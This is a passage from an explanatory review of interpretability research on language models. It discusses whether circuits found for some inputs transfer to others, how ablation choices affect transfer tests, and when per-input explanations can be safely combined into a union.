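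The explanation by duplicates also fits some searches better than others. A search that removes edges one by one keeps only one of p and q. The methods of Wu, Rai and Li and their colleagues score all the parts from the intact model, so they can keep both duplicates or neither. Differences between inputs are then less likely to come from arbitrary choices, although parts with scores near the cutoff can still be kept for one input and removed for another by chance.

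Part of the remaining disagreement comes from different standards for a successful transfer. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found with rare words were right on 92.1 percent of prompts with common words, but circuits found with common words were right on only 71.7 percent of prompts with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. The gap might well have counted as a one-way transfer under the criterion that Rai and colleagues used. Size can't explain the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found, because every circuit in their study had 5 percent of the edges.

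The choice of what to ablate matters even more. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Almost any circuit would seem to transfer under this lenient test. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of the common edges by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only those edges.

Even a strict transfer test can mislead in both directions. A circuit can work on two tasks that use different mechanisms, as the circuit for the mixture of addition and boxes did because it contained parts of both. A circuit can also fail on new inputs when the mechanism is the same, if the search left out something the model uses, which is why many of Drori's circuits failed on new sentences. The test by Bayat Makou and colleagues is more informative than running whole circuits on new inputs, because it isolates the edges that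 seem specific and measures which inputs they help with.

Their conclusion covers only edges between whole components. They didn't test whether the network uses different neurons or features inside a component for different inputs, where Li and Subramani found the greatest variation. The neurons might be interchangeable, like p and q, or different inputs might need different ones. To find out, someone would have to run the neuron circuit for one input on others, not just compare lists of neurons.

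### Combining explanations of single inputs

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explanations of single inputs can be combined if they pass a stricter test. They first describe a way to cheat, which is to invent a separate weight component for every training input x. That component produces the network's output on x when everything else is absent, and it counts as important on x and unimportant on every other input. A final component, never important, makes all the components sum to the network's weights. Each input then has a perfect explanation consisting of a single component, but the collection is only a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works and is useless on a new input.

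The cheat of inventing a piece for each input passes a test that removes all the unimportant pieces at once. It fails a test that lets any selection of them remain, because a piece invented for one input will generally spoil the output on another. This second test applies the earlier rule that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination.

The same rule makes the union safe. Let S(x) be the set of parts needed on input x, and suppose that the network's output on x changes by at most ε whenever all of S(x) is present, whatever else is removed. Now take n inputs and keep only the union

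U = S(x₁) ∪ S(x₂) ∪ … ∪ S(xₙ)

For each input, the union U contains all the needed parts and some unneeded ones. The rule allows any selection of unneeded parts to stay, so keeping only U leaves the output within ε of the original on all n inputs. This error bound doesn't grow as U is extended to cover more inputs.

In the example with five connections, the rule changes the set for input 1 to {a, b, d, e}, because removing d without e changes the output there and both therefore count as needed. The union of the three sets is then the whole network, which gives the right outputs. A safe union may thus leave nothing out. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, only about 2 percent of the live subcomponents are important at an average position, but each is important somewhere, so the union over all the text contains every one. The union may still be much smaller for a narrow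 kind of text, such as closing brackets, and the researchers suggest starting with such cases and combining them into broader ones.

The argument is sound, but it applies only if the network passes the test, and their decomposition doesn't fully pass. As described earlier, a long enough search finds combinations that wreck the model's predictions. This doesn't show that unions fail, because a union is one particular combination that isn't chosen to do harm. Bushnaq and colleagues leave open how much robustness is enough, but suggest requiring robustness to the ablations researchers are likely to perform, on the inputs they care about. Unions are easy to test directly by combining the sets for many groups of inputs and measuring how much the predictions change.

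The circuits in most of the other studies have no such protection. Researchers tested them with everything outside the circuit ablated, and seldom with some of it restored. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a larger circuit matches the full model less closely than a smaller one, even on a single sentence. They measure error as |1 − r|, where r is the circuit's effect on the answer divided by the full model's. The error was 0.267 with 31 edges, but rose to about 80 when they allowed more edges. They explain that such extreme values usually arise when the full model's effect is close to zero, so the figure exaggerates how much worse the larger circuit is.

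Even a perfectly robust union covers only the inputs that went into it, but we can estimate how often a new input will need a part outside it. Suppose we draw 1,001 inputs and set one aside at random. The chance that this input needs a part outside the union of the other 1,000 equals the expected share of the 1,001 inputs that need a part no other input in the sample needs. So if 30 of about 1,000 inputs each need such a part, roughly 3 percent of new inputs will need a part that the union lacks. This estimate assumes that the new inputs come from the same source as the old ones.
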